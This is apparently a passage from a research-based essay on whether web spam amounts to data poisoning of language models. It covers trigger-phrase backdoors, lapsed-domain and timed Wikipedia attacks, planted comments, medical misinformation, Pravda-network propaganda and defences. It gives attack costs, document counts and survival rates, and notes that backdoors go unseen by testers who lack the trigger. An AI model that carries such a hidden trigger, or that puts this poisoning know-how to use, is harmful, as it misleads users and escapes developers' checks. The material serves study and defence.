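Developers may also have avoided harm by spending more. If half of new pages are machine-written, a developer who needs a billion new human-written pages has to collect two billion and pay to tell them apart. The model may be as good as before, but it costs more to make. Companies that saved copies of the web before 2023 have an advantage over newcomers, as Shumailov and colleagues predicted, although anyone can still download Common Crawl's old archives.

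Average test scores could also miss a loss of rare knowledge. Suppose 1% of a test's questions concern obscure subjects. If a new model's accuracy on those falls from 60% to 30%, but its accuracy on the rest rises from 80% to 85%, its overall score still rises from 79.8% to 84.5%. The model may sound just as confident about the obscure subjects as before, because language models in collapse experiments can stay fluent while they lose facts, as *SynthSentry* notes.

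Researchers could detect such a loss by training two models of the same size on pages from the same months. One would be trained on the usual mix of human-written and machine-written text, and the other on an equal amount of text known to be human-written. The researchers could then compare the models' answers to questions about little-known plants, small towns and discontinued kettles.

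## Whether web spam amounts to data poisoning

Research on model collapse concerns unintended damage. Someone could also put text on the web to change how a future model behaves, and a very small amount might be enough. If ordinary spam worked the same way, filtering most of it from a training corpus would not make the rest safe.

### What poisoning requires

Data poisoning requires someone who intends to affect a model, material designed to cause that effect, and a way for that material to enter the training corpus.

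People who publish an advertising slideshow about moles write it to keep readers clicking and seeing ads. They don't care what a model learns from it, so the slideshow meets neither the intent nor the design requirement for data poisoning. A company that publishes articles so that chatbots will recommend its kettle does intend to affect AI, but it usually wants chatbots to find the page when they search the web now, rather than to influence models trained later.

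Spam often does have a path into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of the text that strangers add to other people's web pages would get there. In their own copies of archived pages, they replaced real comments with test comments and then processed the pages much as a developer would. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the test comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for Olmo 3:

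3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

About one in 750 attempts to plant a comment would reach the corpus, though the true figure would be lower because many live sites block automated comments. The text of automated ads would not reach it, because Common Crawl's saved copy of the page doesn't include that text. Spam articles probably get in more often than planted comments, since a spammer who owns a page doesn't need to find a comment box.

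### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an outsider could alter some widely used datasets. Several large image collections contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. Spammers buy such domains for their links, but a buyer could also change the pictures that later users download. In 2023, controlling 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections would have cost at most $60 a year.

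To test whether so few images could affect a model, the team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of a collection of about 400 million. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted 60% of the time.

Wikipedia had a different weakness, which was that developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and a snapshot can preserve a false edit that editors soon remove. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attack could have affected 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

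They found no sign that anyone had used the lapsed-domain attack. One domain in one collection fitted the pattern, but its new owner was a domain speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement, so the spam had entered the dataset by accident.

Six of the ten datasets in the study now come with content hashes, which let users check that a picture has not changed. The team also added this check to the most popular download tool. It notified Wikipedia too, but reports no fix there. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

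These results apply only partly to chatbots. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so someone who buys a lapsed domain cannot change an old archive, but any new pages they put there may enter the next one.

### Why a fixed number of documents matters more than a percentage

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, developers of large models would be fairly safe, because their corpus would dilute anything an outsider could add.

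In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents in the training data meant to make a model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

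The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Filling 0.1% of the smallest model's standard training set of about 12 billion tokens would have taken about 7,100 of them, and filling 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens would have taken about 155,000. The attack needed no more than 250 for either model, which is 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. A growing corpus therefore does not dilute the attack, and it gives an attacker more places to plant the documents. Souly and colleagues got similar results when they made a model switch from English to German, and when they planted examples in the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

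The result is harder to apply to deployed models. The leading ones have far more than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested, and the pattern may not hold at that scale. The behaviours tested were also simple, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted behaviour survives the training that developers do before release. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that it can, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and got a less worrying result. At the highest dose, their largest model favoured the planted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Later training shrank this gap from 19 points to 2.6, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than small ones. One possible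 reason for the different results is that ordinary training examples change a model's general opinions but never include an attacker's secret phrase.

### Why spam does not work like the 250 documents

The 250 planted documents all paired the same rare phrase with the same response, and nothing else in the corpus paired that phrase with a different one. The number of documents cannot explain why the attack worked, because training corpora almost certainly contain far more than 250 spam pages. Ten thousand content-farm articles about kettles lack this pattern because they praise different kettles for different reasons. They may still affect a model's style, for example by making its tone more cheerful or making it use "notably" more often.

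Factual errors differ from secret phrases because the training data also contains true claims that contradict them. If one spam page gives a wrong dose and a thousand give the right one, a model will probably learn the right one. The proportion of false pages therefore probably still matters for facts, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

Spam comes closest to poisoning when many pages repeat the same error. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this by adding false medical articles to The Pile, a widely used training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (one million of 100 billion) with vaccine misinformation led to 4.8% more harmful content, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 articles, and the team could generate 150,000 in a day. NYU Langone, the researchers'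 institution, reports that standard medical tests did not reveal which models had learned from the false articles.

The experiment shows that a small, consistent set of falsehoods can affect a model trained on it, but not that anyone has done this to a deployed medical chatbot. The 4.8% increase is also a much smaller effect than the near-total control that Souly and colleagues had over a single phrase.

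According to TechSpot, the researchers also warn of "incidental" poisoning by misinformation that is already online. This is pollution rather than a deliberate attack, but a content farm whose model made the same dosing mistake on 2,000 pages could do as much damage as the simulated attack. The danger depends on how often AI spam repeats the same falsehood, which none of these studies measured.

### The Pravda network

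The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is hard to classify. Its about 150 sites mostly repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It looks like a content farm, but its aim seems to be political.

The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to target chatbots rather than human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for NewsGuard, quote John Mark Dougan, a Moscow-based propagandist, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that he had the idea, but it doesn't prove that the network's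 operators were acting on it.

The evidence of intent is stronger for a different Russian operator, the Social Design Agency. Leaked documents describe its plans to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 web pages for a German project, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg investigation.

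The Pravda network's content can also reach training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a group that studies disinformation, reports that the network's content appears in Common Crawl. An earlier DFRLab investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, found links to the network's sites on Wikipedia, which could carry their claims into a corpus indirectly. The design requirement is the one the network is least likely to meet, because reposted news does not teach a model a specific response. Still, many copies of one claim might have some of the effect that Graf and colleagues produced with brands.

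NewsGuard's 2025 audit made the network widely known. Ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard examined only the chatbots' answers, so it could not establish whether the claims came from search results or training data.

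*LLMs grooming or data voids?* offers a more ordinary explanation than grooming, which means flooding the web with claims so that AI systems will repeat them. It points instead to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds whatever exists, just as a rare query about a discontinued kettle may lead to a spam page.

The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were responses to narrow questions, such as those about detailed stories of biological laboratories in Armenia, and none were responses to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Most of these 34 answers described the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation.

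The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure ones, and for mixing claims the chatbot repeated with claims it flagged as false. The Decoder's breakdown counts debunked claims separately, which weakens the last objection. The researchers' study is small and used only English questions.

Later audits of other Russian sources also found that results depend on the question asked. The think tank Demos tested claims from a Russian organization under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO research centre, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election.

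| Audit | Subject of the questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories from the Pravda network | False claim repeated | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Broad and narrow Kremlin claims | False claim supported | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims by one sanctioned organization | Claim supported or amplified | About 17% |
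| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | False or contested claim repeated | 70% and 71% (two models) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election | Source owned or influenced by a hostile state cited | 4.0% in Latvian, 9.8% in English, 34.6% in Russian |

A chatbot can cite a state outlet in order to contradict it, so the Latvian figures are not error rates. But the gap between languages suggests that someone who asks in Russian gets much worse sources. The share did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

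A data void, or shortage of good pages on a topic, explains why a propaganda page reaches the top of the search results, but someone may have published the page to exploit that shortage. The audits are therefore better evidence against altered training than against deliberate manipulation of search.

### Telling the effects of search from the effects of training

Counting citations is a poor test of whether a model learned a claim in training. When a chatbot cites a page it has fetched, the search alone can explain the answer, and a model that did learn the claim in training might repeat it without citing anything. In the April 2025 study, only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link as support. The other 17 could have drawn on other websites or on training, or the model could have made them up.

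Several tests would help to separate the two routes:

- *Turn off the search.* If the model stops making the claim, the search was probably responsible. If it continues, it may have learned the claim or may just be agreeing with the question. Researchers can check this by also asking about equally plausible false claims that they have invented themselves.
- *Compare dates.* A model cannot have learned a story in training if the story first appeared after its training data ends.
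- *Block the network's sites from the search.* If the answers improve at once, the cause was retrieval, since blocking a site does not change the model.
- *Train two models that differ only in the network's pages.* This is the most expensive test, but also the only one that could blame the network itself for a learned claim, because the sites repost stories that also appear elsewhere.

So far, the evidence for an effect through search is much stronger than for an effect through training. DFRLab reports further signs that language models have taken in the network's content, but a page's presence in Common Crawl does not show that it passed a developer's filters or changed a model. ISD, a research organization that found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbot answers, says outsiders have too little access to data to assess whether large-scale grooming is happening.

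### Defences against planted training data

A content hash is a short code that software computes from a file. If the file changes, its hash no longer matches the original, and the user can discard the file. This prevents anyone from swapping a picture after a dataset's release, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of 2.9 million pictures from one old collection that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash cannot show whether the original was trustworthy, so it offers little protection for a fresh crawl of the web. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest delaying each snapshot so that editors have time to remove bad edits. A five-minute delay would catch about half of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, and a one-day delay would catch about 90%.

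They also mention accepting a claim only if it appears on many different websites. That would exclude a claim found on only one page, but it could favour a network that posts the same story on 150 sites.

Vetting sources avoids this problem if the developer knows which sites belong together. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They believed that nobody had filtered state propaganda this way before. Such a list needs constant updating and misses copies on unlisted sites. For planted comments, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately from the main text. The model would then also lose honest comments, such as a customer's warning about a kettle's lid.

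An audit searches a finished corpus for material that should not be there. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora, which had already passed quality filters. Many of the articles may be ordinary news, but their presence shows that general filters do not screen out state publishers. An audit by web address can find only publishers that someone has listed. If 250 planted documents were among the 9.7 billion left after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates, they would be one in 39 million. Outsiders can audit only the corpora that developers publish.

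Tests after training catch false claims better than hidden behaviours. In the medical study, Alber and colleagues could not repair the damage with better prompts or further training, according to TechSpot. But a program that checked the models' answers against a database of established medical knowledge caught a high percentage of the misinformation. No comparable database lists the phrases that an attacker might choose to trigger a hidden behaviour. The models that Souly and colleagues trained wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared in their input, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.
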